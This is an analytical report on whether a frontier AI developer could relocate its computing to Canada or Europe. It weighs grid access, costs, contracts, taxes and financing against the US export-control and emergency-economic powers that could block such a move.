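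A newcomer's best chance of connecting is the next phase. Under a regulation in force since June 2026, projects that bring dedicated new generation or storage go to the front of the connection queue. AESO published a draft procedure that month and took comments until mid-July. AESO's *Phase 2A* (2026), updated on 8 September, did not yet announce a final version. The Pembina Institute (2026), a clean-energy research group, objected that the draft accepted only thermal power plants, which in Alberta are mostly gas-fired. Under those rules, a developer could not move up the queue by building a wind farm with batteries.

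AESO has also developed a "bridging" option, which lets a limited amount of new demand connect earlier if the customer agrees to cut its use when the grid is short of power. This would suit training AI models better than running them for users.

A site near a gas supply still needs turbines, which are in short supply. A developer that places a new order for large turbines in late 2026 might not have them running before 2029 or 2030. It could save time by buying into a project that already has a place in a manufacturer's queue.

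Alberta's technology minister, Nate Glubish, was more optimistic. In June 2026 he said that gigawatt-scale campuses would break ground that summer and that the first would be running within 12 to 18 months, according to *Anthropic’s AI shutdown and the risk to Canada’s data centres*, a Digital Journal article. Abilene got its first chips in about 13 months, so a campus that already has permits and equipment could have its first building running in that time. Completing a full gigawatt in 12 to 18 months would be far faster than the construction at Abilene or New Carlisle.

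Some proposals are many times larger. In December 2024 the investor Kevin O'Leary announced Wonder Valley, a gas-powered campus near Grande Prairie with a planned capacity of 7.5 gigawatts, more than half of Alberta's record demand. A developer couldn't rely on it without evidence that turbines had been ordered and the first phase financed.

### Other provinces

British Columbia also rations power for data centres. From 2026 it is setting aside 300 megawatts for AI data centres and 100 megawatts for others, and will allocate both by auction, according to a survey of other regions in Hydro-Québec's filing. Even a developer that won the whole AI block would have only 300 megawatts. Telus has federal backing for three sites in the province but had not secured all the power for them by July.

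Ontario has the largest population of any province and a big technology workforce, but it was an uncertain choice at the start of 2026. In 2025 its government proposed a law that would make data centres meet provincial criteria before connecting to the grid. Hydro-Québec said in its February filing that both Ontario and Manitoba had paused to decide how to treat data centres.

Saskatchewan was quicker to accept a large project, and its Sherwood site will use about a tenth as much power as the province's grid now supplies. The Digital Journal article mentions room for nearly another gigawatt there, supported by nuclear power. That would equal about a third of the province's current demand, and Saskatchewan has not yet built a nuclear power station.

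### Federal money

The federal government mainly wants to provide computing for Canadians. Its 2024 Sovereign AI Compute Strategy set aside C$2 billion, according to a sponsored article in The Logic. A broader AI strategy worth more than C$3.5 billion followed in June 2026. It includes a C$1 billion fund that helps Canadian companies buy computing power.

These are small sums for a frontier developer. Hemmadi cites a federal estimate that an AI data centre can cost up to C$33.5 million per megawatt, including chips. At that price, C$2 billion would pay for about 60 megawatts.

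A foreign developer could not apply directly for the Canadian government's help with large sites. From 15 January to 15 February 2026, "qualified Canadian organizations" could propose data centres of more than 100 megawatts, according to DLA Piper (2026). Successful applicants would sign a memorandum of understanding and then discuss possible support. Under the criteria in the Government of Canada's *Enabling large-scale sovereign AI data centres*, sites should serve a broad range of Canadian clients. A Canadian landlord might rent some of a supported site to an American company, but a site built mainly for one foreign developer would not fit the criteria.

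The call drew 160 proposals, which would add 850 megawatts by 2030. That averages only about 5 megawatts each, so either most of their capacity would open after 2030 or many applicants fell far short of the required size. By July the government had announced support for just one development, Telus's three sites in British Columbia. The Government of Canada (2026) presented that project as a way to give Canadian innovators, researchers and businesses the computing they need.

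A developer could still rent privately, as Cerebras and CoreWeave have done. Vince Valentini, an analyst at TD Cowen, thinks provincial governments and utilities may favour Canadian companies over foreign cloud providers when they allocate power. If he is right, an American developer would do better renting from Bell than competing with it for a grid connection.

### Canada's advantages and limits

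Canada's cold climate offers only a small cost advantage. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that cooling a 100-megawatt data centre over its life costs $60 million more in a hot part of the United States than in a cool place like Finland. They value the whole data centre at about $10 billion, so the saving is around 0.6 percent.

Being near the United States probably helps more. Engineers in San Francisco could fly to Vancouver in under three hours and would share its time zone. Suppliers could send replacement parts by road.

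Data would also travel a shorter distance to American users from Canada than from Europe. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip between Montreal and New York takes at least 5 milliseconds, compared with about 60 between Frankfurt and New York. The difference hardly matters for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write an answer, but it could matter for voice conversations. During a planned move, a Canadian site could serve customers on the American east coast almost as well as a site in Ohio.

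The same closeness means Canadian builders compete with American ones for equipment. Hemmadi reports shortages of chillers, generators, transformers and the glass for fibre-optic cables on both sides of the border. Shandal and colleagues rate Canada well on power, land and funding, but less well on permitting and speed. In the Carnegie estimates, most Canadian projects would start about as late as French or Finnish ones.

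Local opposition is growing too. Hundreds of people have repeatedly protested in Vancouver, where Telus plans one of its sites. In Sherwood, protesters interrupted the council meeting that approved Bell's data centre. Residents later asked for a federal impact assessment, but the agency responsible told them it was too late.

### Would Canada make a developer more independent?

Canada looks much weaker as a refuge from the US government. It sells most of its exports to the United States, much of its internet traffic passes through American networks, and American companies provide much of its cloud computing. If Canada sheltered a developer against the US government's wishes, Washington could use any of these dependencies to put pressure on it.

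American law also reaches American companies in Canada. According to the Digital Journal article, the US Cloud Act can require them to hand over data from servers abroad, and the June order made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 from Canadians as well. Graeme Harrison, who runs a Calgary investment fund, thinks the order will discourage gigawatt-scale training sites outside the United States, because investors won't pay for them if the US government can ban the models they produce. His other company runs data centres for finished models, so he has an interest in investment going to those instead. Alberta's government was still promoting Meta's campus weeks after the order, which counts somewhat against his prediction. But Meta is not trying to escape American control, so its project is weak evidence of whether investors would support a developer that was.

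Defenders of the idea reply that hosting a leading developer would strengthen Canada's position. If a company in Canada built AI that could do most human work, other countries would depend on it, and the United States would have more to lose from a confrontation with Canada. Canada would also have physical control of the data centres.

Canada gains little bargaining power from hosting the developer before it has such a system. If the developer already has one in the United States, Washington has strong reason to stop the developer from leaving. Canada's position would improve only if the developer first built up a large Canadian operation and then made its breakthrough there. This is imaginable in a planned move that Washington tolerated for years, but it would not help a company forced out in 2027. The EU has a much larger market and would be better placed to resist American pressure, though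 it would be less convenient for the company.

### When Canada could supply one newcomer

These are rough estimates on the same basis as the European ones, for a developer that has no Canadian site and commits the money at the end of 2026.

| Capacity for one developer | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW | End of 2027 | Late 2029 | Late 2031 |
| 1 GW on one campus | Spring 2030 | Mid-2032 | End of 2035 |
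| 3 GW on three campuses | Spring 2032 | Mid-2035 | End of 2039 |

The developer would probably need to rent most of CoreWeave's share of Sherwood to have 100 megawatts by the end of 2027, and Bell would have to open the site on time. The middle date uses the same assumptions as the European one. The late case allows 18 months to win a province's approval, then three years until the first chips.

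For a gigawatt, the early date assumes that the developer buys an Alberta project that already has permits and has turbines on order, and that the campus then opens and grows as quickly as in the early European case. Since AESO has already allocated its capacity for 2027 and 2028, the campus would have to start on its own gas power or accept the bridging conditions. The middle case also uses the European timings. In the late case, the developer waits two years for a place in Alberta's new system and three more for its first chips, then adds 250 megawatts a year. The developer would be very unlikely to build the same campus in Quebec, where all new data centres together might get about 340 megawatts by 2035.

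The dates for 3 gigawatts assume the same gaps between campuses as the European dates. They may be optimistic, because Alberta and Saskatchewan would have to supply most of the power. Three gigawatts would also be at least three-quarters of all the capacity that companies have announced for Canada by 2030.

Canada would therefore be no faster than Europe in the early and middle cases. But a developer could build in both at once, since the sites would use different grids and mostly different construction crews. In the middle case, a developer with one campus in Canada and one in Europe would reach 2 gigawatts, the capacity Cahalane thinks Anthropic needs, by mid-2032, about 18 months sooner than by building only in Europe.

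## What a move would cost

Building a data centre in Finland or Alberta costs roughly as much as building the same one in Texas. A developer that moved would lose more from opening later and still owing money on American contracts than from any difference in construction costs. If it lost its American computing before the foreign sites were ready, it would also lose most of its sales.

### What location changes

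Most of the money in an AI data centre goes on chips and servers, which cost about the same everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite a Bank of America estimate that this equipment makes up about 80 percent of the capital cost. Their own model uses a breakdown from Epoch AI, in which the share is around 70 percent. The rest is mostly construction, cooling and electrical equipment. If all of that cost 20 percent more in the host country, the whole project would cost only 4 to 6 percent more.

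Their financial model simulates a hypothetical 100-megawatt site with GB200 chips over twelve years in each of ten countries. It takes the site's income, subtracts spending on equipment, electricity, staff and taxes, and adds the business's estimated value at the end. The result, called the life-cycle value, is roughly $10 billion in today's money for an American site. The table shows the loss when one assumption changes.

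| Change to the American site | Loss | Relevance to a move |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a year late | $543 million | Applies if the foreign site takes a year longer |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million | Close to Grimm's gap between America and Europe |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million | Lost abroad unless the host offers its own |
| 20 percent tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers bearing 60 percent of it | $172 million | A cost of staying, which a foreign site would avoid |

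The delay figure comes from discounting, which treats money received later as worth less today. The model uses a rate of 6 percent a year after inflation, an estimate of what capital costs a big technology company. At that rate, a dollar due in a year is worth about 94 cents now. If all the site's earnings and spending move back a year, a value of $10 billion falls by about $566 million, close to the figure in the table. Because the model discounts in whole years, the losses from other delays are uneven, at $353 million for six months and $877 million for eighteen months.

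This calculation assumes that the developer eventually earns the same profits, but a developer that falls behind its rivals might not. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how more computing leads to better models, which bring in customers and help build the next generation, but they don't estimate the cost of losing that advantage.

They also find that a 5 percent rise in revenue adds about 8.5 percent to the site's value. If a fall in revenue has an equally strong effect, the omission could amount to about $850 million per site for a developer that earned 5 percent less because its models were behind, considerably more than the delay itself costs.

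Revenue is also the least certain part of the model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that an hour on a GB200 GPU initially sells for $10 and that the chips are in use 70 percent of the time. The site then earns about $24 million per megawatt in its first year at full capacity. Anthropic pays much less in West Virginia ($16 million) and Tydal ($12.5 million). The comparison is imperfect because the model's prices fall as the chips age, while the contract figures are six-year averages. But if real prices are lower than the model assumes, a year's delay costs less and the price of electricity matters more.

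### How countries rank

The United Arab Emirates comes first in the model, with a life-cycle value 3.5 percent above that of the United States, which is second. Finland and Canada come next, India is fifth and Germany is last. If American projects were nine months faster, the United States would come first.

A year's delay costs an American site about 5.4 percent of its value. That would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, so Finland, Canada and India must each trail it by less than that now. A planned move to Finland or Canada would therefore lose less than about $540 million per 100 megawatts, or $5.4 billion per gigawatt if the costs scale evenly. Germany's extra eighteen months would cost nearly $900 million per 100 megawatts, before any difference in electricity prices.

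Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the UAE would also lose its lead if there were a war in the Gulf. Its value would fall to 1.7 percent below that of the United States in a short war, and to 7.8 percent below in a longer one, which would put the country sixth.

The rankings assume that a data centre can charge the same prices in every country. Phillips-Robins and colleagues checked what Amazon and Google charged for an older generation of Nvidia chips and found that prices in most of the ten countries were within a 10 percent band. Differences within that band could still change the rankings, because a 5 percent difference in revenue matters more than a year's delay. They would matter less to a developer that used the chips for its own training, since it would not be selling computing locally.

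### The electricity bill

Grimm puts the price of electricity at $90 per megawatt-hour in Europe and $48 in the United States. A one-gigawatt site at full load uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year, so its electricity would cost about $370 million more per year in Europe.

The Canadian federal estimate of up to C$33.5 million per megawatt, including chips, would put the capital cost of such a site at about US$24 billion. The extra electricity would cost about 1.5 percent of that each year, or 6 percent over a four-year chip life.

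Grimm's American price seems low for a data centre, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use $75 for all-in power costs. The table compares these prices with Quebec's, before and after Hydro-Québec's proposed increase, at an exchange rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar.

| Price | US$ per megawatt-hour | Annual bill for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Grimm | 48 | $420 million |
| United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues | 75 | $657 million |
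| Europe, Grimm | 90 | $788 million |
| Quebec, current rate | About 50 | About $440 million |
| Quebec, proposed rate | About 93 | About $810 million |

If Grimm's prices leave out network charges, Europe's all-in price is also higher than $90. If it is twice the U.S. price of $75, in line with his remark that European prices are "often twice as high", the extra bill would be about $660 million a year instead of $370 million. Quebec's current rate is about the same as Grimm's U.S. price, but its proposed rate is slightly higher than his European price, so the regulator's decision on the new rate matters to a developer choosing between Canada and Europe.

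Even the larger difference, $660 million, is only about ten days' revenue, since a gigawatt earns about $2 billion a month at the model's initial prices. Phillips-Robins and colleagues conclude that companies should be willing to pay at least double the American price for power if it lets them open a year sooner. By the same reasoning, a place with very cheap hydropower is a poor choice if the developer has to wait an extra year for a power connection.

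A developer that runs its own gas plant only until its grid connection is ready would be more exposed to the price of turbines than to the price of gas. In the model, doubling the price of turbines adds $168 million to the cost of a 100-megawatt site, while doubling the price of gas adds $20 million. A campus in Alberta that stayed off the grid would buy fuel for much longer, so the price of gas would matter more.

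### Contracts that outlast the move

Anthropic's American contracts are a much bigger expense. The amended prospectus of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion of this is due by the end of September 2027. About half of the total, $451.6 billion, is due before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Augment notes that Anthropic may also have to pay another $150 billion to $175 billion under agreements without fixed amounts.

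Anthropic could get out of some of these obligations. *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), a note by the investment firm AdValorem, reports that about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion disclosed a week earlier was under agreements that could be terminated or whose conditions had not yet been met. The biggest cancellable contract is with SpaceX and will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity arrives. Tom's Hardware reports that the contract's 90-day exit clause applies only after initial periods that end in January and March 2027.

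The agreements with Google and Amazon are much harder to leave. According to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, Anthropic must make up any shortfall against its minimum payments and can cancel only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Lawyers would have to determine whether an American order that stopped Google from supplying Anthropic would also end Anthropic's duty to pay, and over $100 billion could depend on the answer.

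In a planned move, the developer could spend some of this money abroad. Amazon and Google both have data centres in Europe and Canada, and either might agree to count computing there towards the minimum. Contracts for a particular building, such as TeraWulf's in Kentucky, do not allow this.

During a planned move, Anthropic would also pay for old and new sites at the same time. At the prices it pays in Tydal and West Virginia, a gigawatt of rented computing costs $12.5 billion to $16 billion a year. Anthropic could use both the old and new sites as long as demand exceeds its supply of computing. If demand weakened, it could drop the SpaceX capacity, freeing about $37 billion a year, enough to pay for 2 to 3 gigawatts abroad.

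Leased chips are another problem. In October 2026 several banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of equipment from Broadcom and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover part of the lenders' loss, up to about $43 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*, citing Fortune. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA says TPUs are harder to re-lease than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Broadcom therefore has a strong financial reason to oppose a move.

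### What a forced exit would cost

A forced exit would cut off the income that pays for these contracts. Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. If the company could not serve any customers, it would lose more revenue in two days than running a gigawatt of computing in Europe would add to its electricity bill in a year at Grimm's prices.

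Anthropic might be able to keep most of its revenue for a while with a quarter of its fleet, because paying customers account for at most 27 percent of its spending on computing. To do this, it would have to stop nearly all training and research, and so give up its future models.

Renting replacements at short notice would be expensive. Anthropic says that short-term computing usually costs more per unit. In the third quarter, the company swung from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. AdValorem, citing Reuters, attributes much of that swing to a $5 billion charge for short-term computing, which the company incurred while its regular suppliers were still delivering.

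Anthropic has about $250 billion in reserves. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its stock-market listing in November added roughly $105 billion before fees. With no revenue, Anthropic could meet its whole payment schedule for about two and a half years, or last a little over three if it could drop everything that was cancellable or conditional. Neither estimate includes salaries or the cost of new sites, and banks might withdraw their credit well before the money ran out.

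By comparison, the middle estimates for a first gigawatt campus in Europe or Canada are in mid-2032, more than five years away. Even if the US government froze none of its money, Anthropic could not simply keep paying for its American campus until a foreign one was ready. It would have to renegotiate, raise more capital or go through bankruptcy.

### Taxes on leaving

Taxes depend on what the company moves abroad. If an American company reorganizes under a new foreign parent and its existing shareholders own at least 80 percent of that parent, the United States generally taxes the parent as an American company. The main exception is for groups with at least a quarter of their staff, assets and income in the new home country, so a company that moved its legal address to London but kept its computers in Indiana would not qualify.

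Transferring the models to a foreign company could be far more expensive. The federal corporate tax rate is 21 percent. A successful model is worth much more than it cost to develop, so most of its value would be taxable gain. Suppose the tax authorities valued the models, software and other intangible assets at $500 billion, less than half of Anthropic's market value. The tax would be up to $105 billion, about as much as the company received from its listing. Anthropic might owe this at once or over many years, depending on how it made the transfer.

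Chips could also bring a tax bill, even though they lose value quickly. American companies can deduct the full price of new equipment in the first year, so if they later sell it to a foreign affiliate, they may owe tax on whatever it is still worth. Equipment used mainly abroad does not qualify for the immediate deduction. In the Carnegie model, losing that deduction costs $61 million per 100-megawatt site.

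A developer could avoid most of these taxes by staying an American company, keeping ownership of its models and renting computing abroad, but it would still have to obey orders like the one that shut down Fable 5 in June.

### Finding the money abroad

It would be hard to raise as much money in Europe or Canada as Anthropic has. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company's listing raised $81.3 billion, the most ever. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion, including private sales of shares to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Europe received about $58 billion in venture capital in 2025, by Crunchbase's count, compared with about $340 billion in the United States.

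Venture funding is a better guide to the prospects of a start-up founded by departing staff than to those of Anthropic, which can now sell shares to the public. Hindustan Times notes that the company offered shares to the public in Canada, Britain and parts of Europe as well as the United States. A planned move would therefore not necessarily cut it off from capital if it kept its Nasdaq listing.

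A forced exit would make borrowing more expensive when Anthropic needed money most. Under a March 2026 deal, it can cover some of its lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes, which are loans that the holder can exchange for shares. The interest rate is normally 9 percent. If Anthropic doesn't meet certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom can convert the notes into shares at 85 percent of the market price. Anthropic would probably fail to meet those conditions if it lost its American computing.

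Governments could try to fill the gap. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that runs a podcast on AI and other global problems, Leicht estimated that it would cost a group of allied countries about $500 billion over four years to build a frontier model themselves, a figure he called an educated guess. He thinks Europe, Canada, Britain, Australia, Japan and South Korea could afford it together. But he doubts that any finance ministry would agree, because the project would have no clear way to earn the money back and the United States could pressure the participating countries to stop.

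Leicht's estimate of $125 billion a year looks plausible given Anthropic's own commitments, under which it expects to incur $451.6 billion in just over four years. Hosting an existing developer would probably cost governments less than starting from nothing. Anthropic would arrive with staff, models and customers, and its revenue, at the third-quarter pace, would cover more than half of the $125 billion. But it could earn that revenue only if it had enough computing to keep serving its customers.

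## How the US government could block or prolong a move

A developer could find power, data centers and money abroad and still be unable to move, because the US government might stop its chips, funds or models from leaving. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a February 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, makes the fullest case that the government could and would do so.

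### The argument that companies cannot leave

A company that moves to escape the US government's control gains little by renting computing from American cloud providers abroad, since the government can still give those providers orders. The company has to take its own chips, staff, money and intellectual property, including the model weights.

The president could block chip exports through the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules on sensitive goods and technology. He could also block the money for a move under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets a president freeze property in an emergency. Neither step would need a vote in Congress, and executives who defied him could go to prison. Redwood Research therefore thinks keeping a company in the country would be much easier than nationalising it, which would probably require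 Congress's approval.

Moving in secret would be nearly impossible. Chip smugglers usually move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. Hundreds of employees would have to know the plan, and any bank, shipper or cloud provider that helped would be breaking the law too. The developer could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but it would probably lose its competitive position unless it was already very far ahead.

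The last premise is that the government would want to stop the company. Redwood Research compares the shock of such a move to that of Lockheed Martin, the arms maker, announcing a move to Canada. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated American dominance in AI as a matter of national security, and officials might fear that other companies and investors would also leave. If all this is right, a company that threatens to leave over new regulation is mostly bluffing.

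The US government already has most of the powers cited as ways to block or prolong a move, but few of them restrict moves to Europe or Canada today. Their effect would depend largely on how quickly the government could extend them and whether the courts would allow it.

### Chips and the export rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the export rules. BIS's *Part 734*, which defines their scope, counts any shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner" as an export. A developer that flew its own racks to its own data hall in Norway would therefore be exporting them, even without a sale. The rules cover everything in the United States and every American-made item abroad, but many of these items need no licence. Whether one is needed depends on the item, its destination and its user.

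In early December 2026, a developer could probably ship racks of AI chips to Canada or an EU state without a licence. The current requirements for AI chips date from 19 November 2026, when a rule on remote access to advanced semiconductors took effect. Exporters already needed a licence for about 40 countries, and for companies anywhere whose headquarters or parent is in China or another country under a US arms embargo, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's note, confirms that the rule does not ban American chips for data centres in allied countries.

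Anthropic would still have to check who its customers are. Chips need a licence to go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another embargoed country. About 760 of Nvidia's older H100 chips would reach that limit. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that a tenant who trains or supplies models for a Chinese company can also trigger the requirement. Anthropic stopped selling to Chinese-controlled companies in 2025, so the rule would mostly add paperwork.

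Commerce could tighten these rules without Congress. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS can also tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence. Neither power is well suited to a friendly country. The list is meant for places where chips might be diverted to China, and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) ties the new letters to data centres that serve companies from embargoed countries. Commerce would have to claim such a risk in Canada or find another legal basis.

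If Canada joined the list on the same terms, it would matter where the developer is legally based. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the five-country requirement does not apply to recipients with an American parent, as long as the supplier reports to BIS every month. Anthropic could keep bringing chips into Canada without a licence as an American company, but it would need one once it had a Canadian parent.

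A company that objected would also have trouble in court, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export decisions from the ordinary law on challenging federal agencies. The company would have to argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

### The June order as a test

The order that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chip exports to specific Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented.

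Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the letter's terms and legal basis. The letter required a licence for any export of the two models and treated access by a foreign person anywhere as an export. It cited a power in the 2018 Act to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

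On 26 June a second letter allowed certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff to use Mythos 5 again, but it did not cover Fable 5. Four days later Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives the total duration as 18 days.

The legal basis was shaky. Commerce had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology. BIS had told companies in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, and this suggests that BIS did not already have it. The military intelligence rule covers a few named countries, but the letter applied equally to Canadians and Germans. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer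 with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order before the end of the month, which may have left the question unanswered.

Many of these doubts concern remote use, so they would help a departing developer less than they seem to. Copying model weights to a server in Montreal sends them out of the United States, which is much closer to an ordinary export than letting a Canadian chat with a model in Indiana. Commerce would still have to show that the weights count as "technology" under the regulations. The definition requires that technology be needed for the development, production or use of an item, and Mayer Brown points out that the June letter never identified that item.

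An order against moving the weights would also be easier to sustain. Shamir predicted in June that Anthropic's customers would regain access, partly because the order then in force covered foreign researchers at American labs, whom the companies need to develop new models. Those researchers could keep working if the government only forbade the company to send its weights abroad.

No general rule seems to control model weights at present. The November rule removed the only one, according to Holland & Knight. Redwood Research's claim that it would be illegal to move a company's intellectual property therefore overstates current law, although the June episode shows that Commerce could make such a move illegal in a day.

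Under the regulations, sending unclassified technology or software abroad isn't an export if the sender encrypts it end to end to an approved standard and doesn't store it in an embargoed country. A developer might therefore keep an encrypted copy of its weights in Norway even after Commerce imposed export controls on them. But it would need a licence to give the decryption key to any foreign staff whose access to the weights would require one.

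Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly tool for future controls, the export list's temporary category for new technologies. Commerce can put an item there for a year, if the Defense and State departments agree, and can extend the control. In 2020 it used the category for software that analyses satellite images. In eCFR's June 2026 text of *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, the category appears to require a licence for all destinations except Australia, Canada and Britain. Under a control like that, a developer could still send its weights to Montreal or London but would need a licence to send them to Paris.

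### The Diffusion Rule

The US government has tried before to influence where American companies put their computing. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence to export advanced chips to any country except 18 allies and partners. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists Canada, Britain, Norway and ten EU states among the 18. Austria, which invited Anthropic in 2026, was not on the list.

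Large companies could apply for a general authorisation to build data centres around the world. Those that received it had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and the favoured countries, and could put no more than 7 percent in any one country outside that group. According to Redwood Research, they also had to keep at least half their compute in the United States.

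A developer that wanted to build only in Canada or Finland could apparently have used the exception for favoured countries, so the rule might not have stopped it. But Anthropic rents most of its computing from American cloud providers, which would probably have wanted the general authorisation for their business elsewhere. The limits on Amazon and Google would then have restricted how much foreign capacity they could offer Anthropic.

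The Diffusion Rule was stricter about models. It controlled the weights of closed models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, unless an open model was more powerful. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025), this included weights trained abroad on chips covered by US export rules. A developer that had moved to Finland and trained such a model there on Nvidia chips would have come under US export rules again when it sent the weights to another country.

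Companies never had to comply with most of the rule. In May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, though the rule formally remained in the regulations until November 2026. Its replacement targets Chinese companies' access to chips and does not seem to limit how much an American company can build in allied countries.

### Money and emergency powers

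To use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president has to declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad. He can then block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A developer moving abroad would repeatedly create such interests, for example by signing a lease with a Norwegian landlord or transferring shares to a French parent company.

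Redwood Research's legal argument is weakest on the requirement of a foreign threat, because an American company that chooses to move to Paris is not obviously a threat from abroad. Redwood Research expects the government to argue that the threat is powerful AI outside American control, and courts have rarely questioned a president's judgment that an emergency exists. Presidents have also used this law to restrict American investment in foreign chip companies.

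IEEPA exempts personal communications, ordinary travel, humanitarian donations and most "informational materials". The exemption for informational materials helped persuade federal judges to block President Trump's orders against TikTok in 2020, and a developer could argue that it covers model weights. But it does not apply to some items under national-security export controls, so the government might get around it by first placing the weights under those controls.

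In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research thinks this makes little difference to a company trying to leave, because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright prohibition. That seems right, since the law mentions blocking and prohibiting transactions but not tariffs. However, the ruling shows that the Court will enforce limits on the law, which might matter if a president used IEEPA against a company with few foreign ties.

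A freeze would extend beyond American banks, because nearly every large international bank does business in the United States and would refuse to serve a developer under American sanctions. The developer would then struggle to pay salaries and electricity bills even in Europe. Anthropic could lose access to most of its roughly $250 billion in reserves.

European governments might not be able to protect a move from US pressure. In 2018 the EU forbade its companies to comply with renewed American sanctions on Iran, but large companies such as Total left Iran anyway.

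### Foreign factories and data centres

American export rules also cover many chips made outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, they can apply to a foreign-made item if its manufacturer used certain American technology or equipment. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, uses American machines and software. In August 2026 the version of the rule for advanced AI chips covered shipments to any country. The Diffusion Rule had given it that scope, so the November rule may have narrowed it again.

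BIS can target a single foreign company too. It keeps an Entity List of organisations that exporters need a licence to supply. For some of them, the licence requirement also covers foreign-made chips whenever the listed organisation is the buyer, recipient or user. In the best-known case, the United States extended its restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei in 2020 to chips made abroad with American equipment, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. BIS could restrict a developer with a French parent in the same way.

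Chinese chips would not be a safe substitute. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips risked breaking American export rules. It advised companies to confirm with the supplier, before using the chips, that the supplier had all the required permissions (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, 2025).

A developer that rented from a European data-centre operator instead of an American cloud provider would be only partly protected. WilmerHale note that the November rule applies to anyone who possesses the covered hardware, including a data-centre operator that played no part in importing it. If a Norwegian data centre started serving Chinese companies on a large scale, it would need an American licence to keep using the chips it already had. Commerce would need a new rule to impose the same requirement on a data centre serving an American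 developer that had moved abroad, but it could model that rule on the November one.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious reason to doubt that the US government would stop an American company from moving to Canada is that it lets large numbers of chips leave the country. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that it would consider sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, the main US rival, case by case, and American companies are involved in large data centres in the Gulf.

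Redwood Research replies that chip sales keep profits, jobs and tax revenue in America and make other countries rely on American technology. The government can also stop chip sales later but would struggle to bring a company back. This argument is convincing for a company that openly breaks with the United States.

Redwood Research also expects gradual expansion abroad to provoke a backlash, but that prediction is less convincing. Meta's campus in Alberta and Anthropic's rented capacity at Tydal leave both companies under American control, and the US government has not blocked either project. Officials also disagree about chip controls. BIS described the November rule as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale interprets as a sign of division within the government.

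A company that moved its headquarters but kept using American data centres would need no export licence for the chips, but they would still be under US jurisdiction. If foreign investors took control of the company, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States could also review the deal, and the president could block it. In 2018, President Trump blocked Broadcom, then based in Singapore, from buying the American chip designer Qualcomm.

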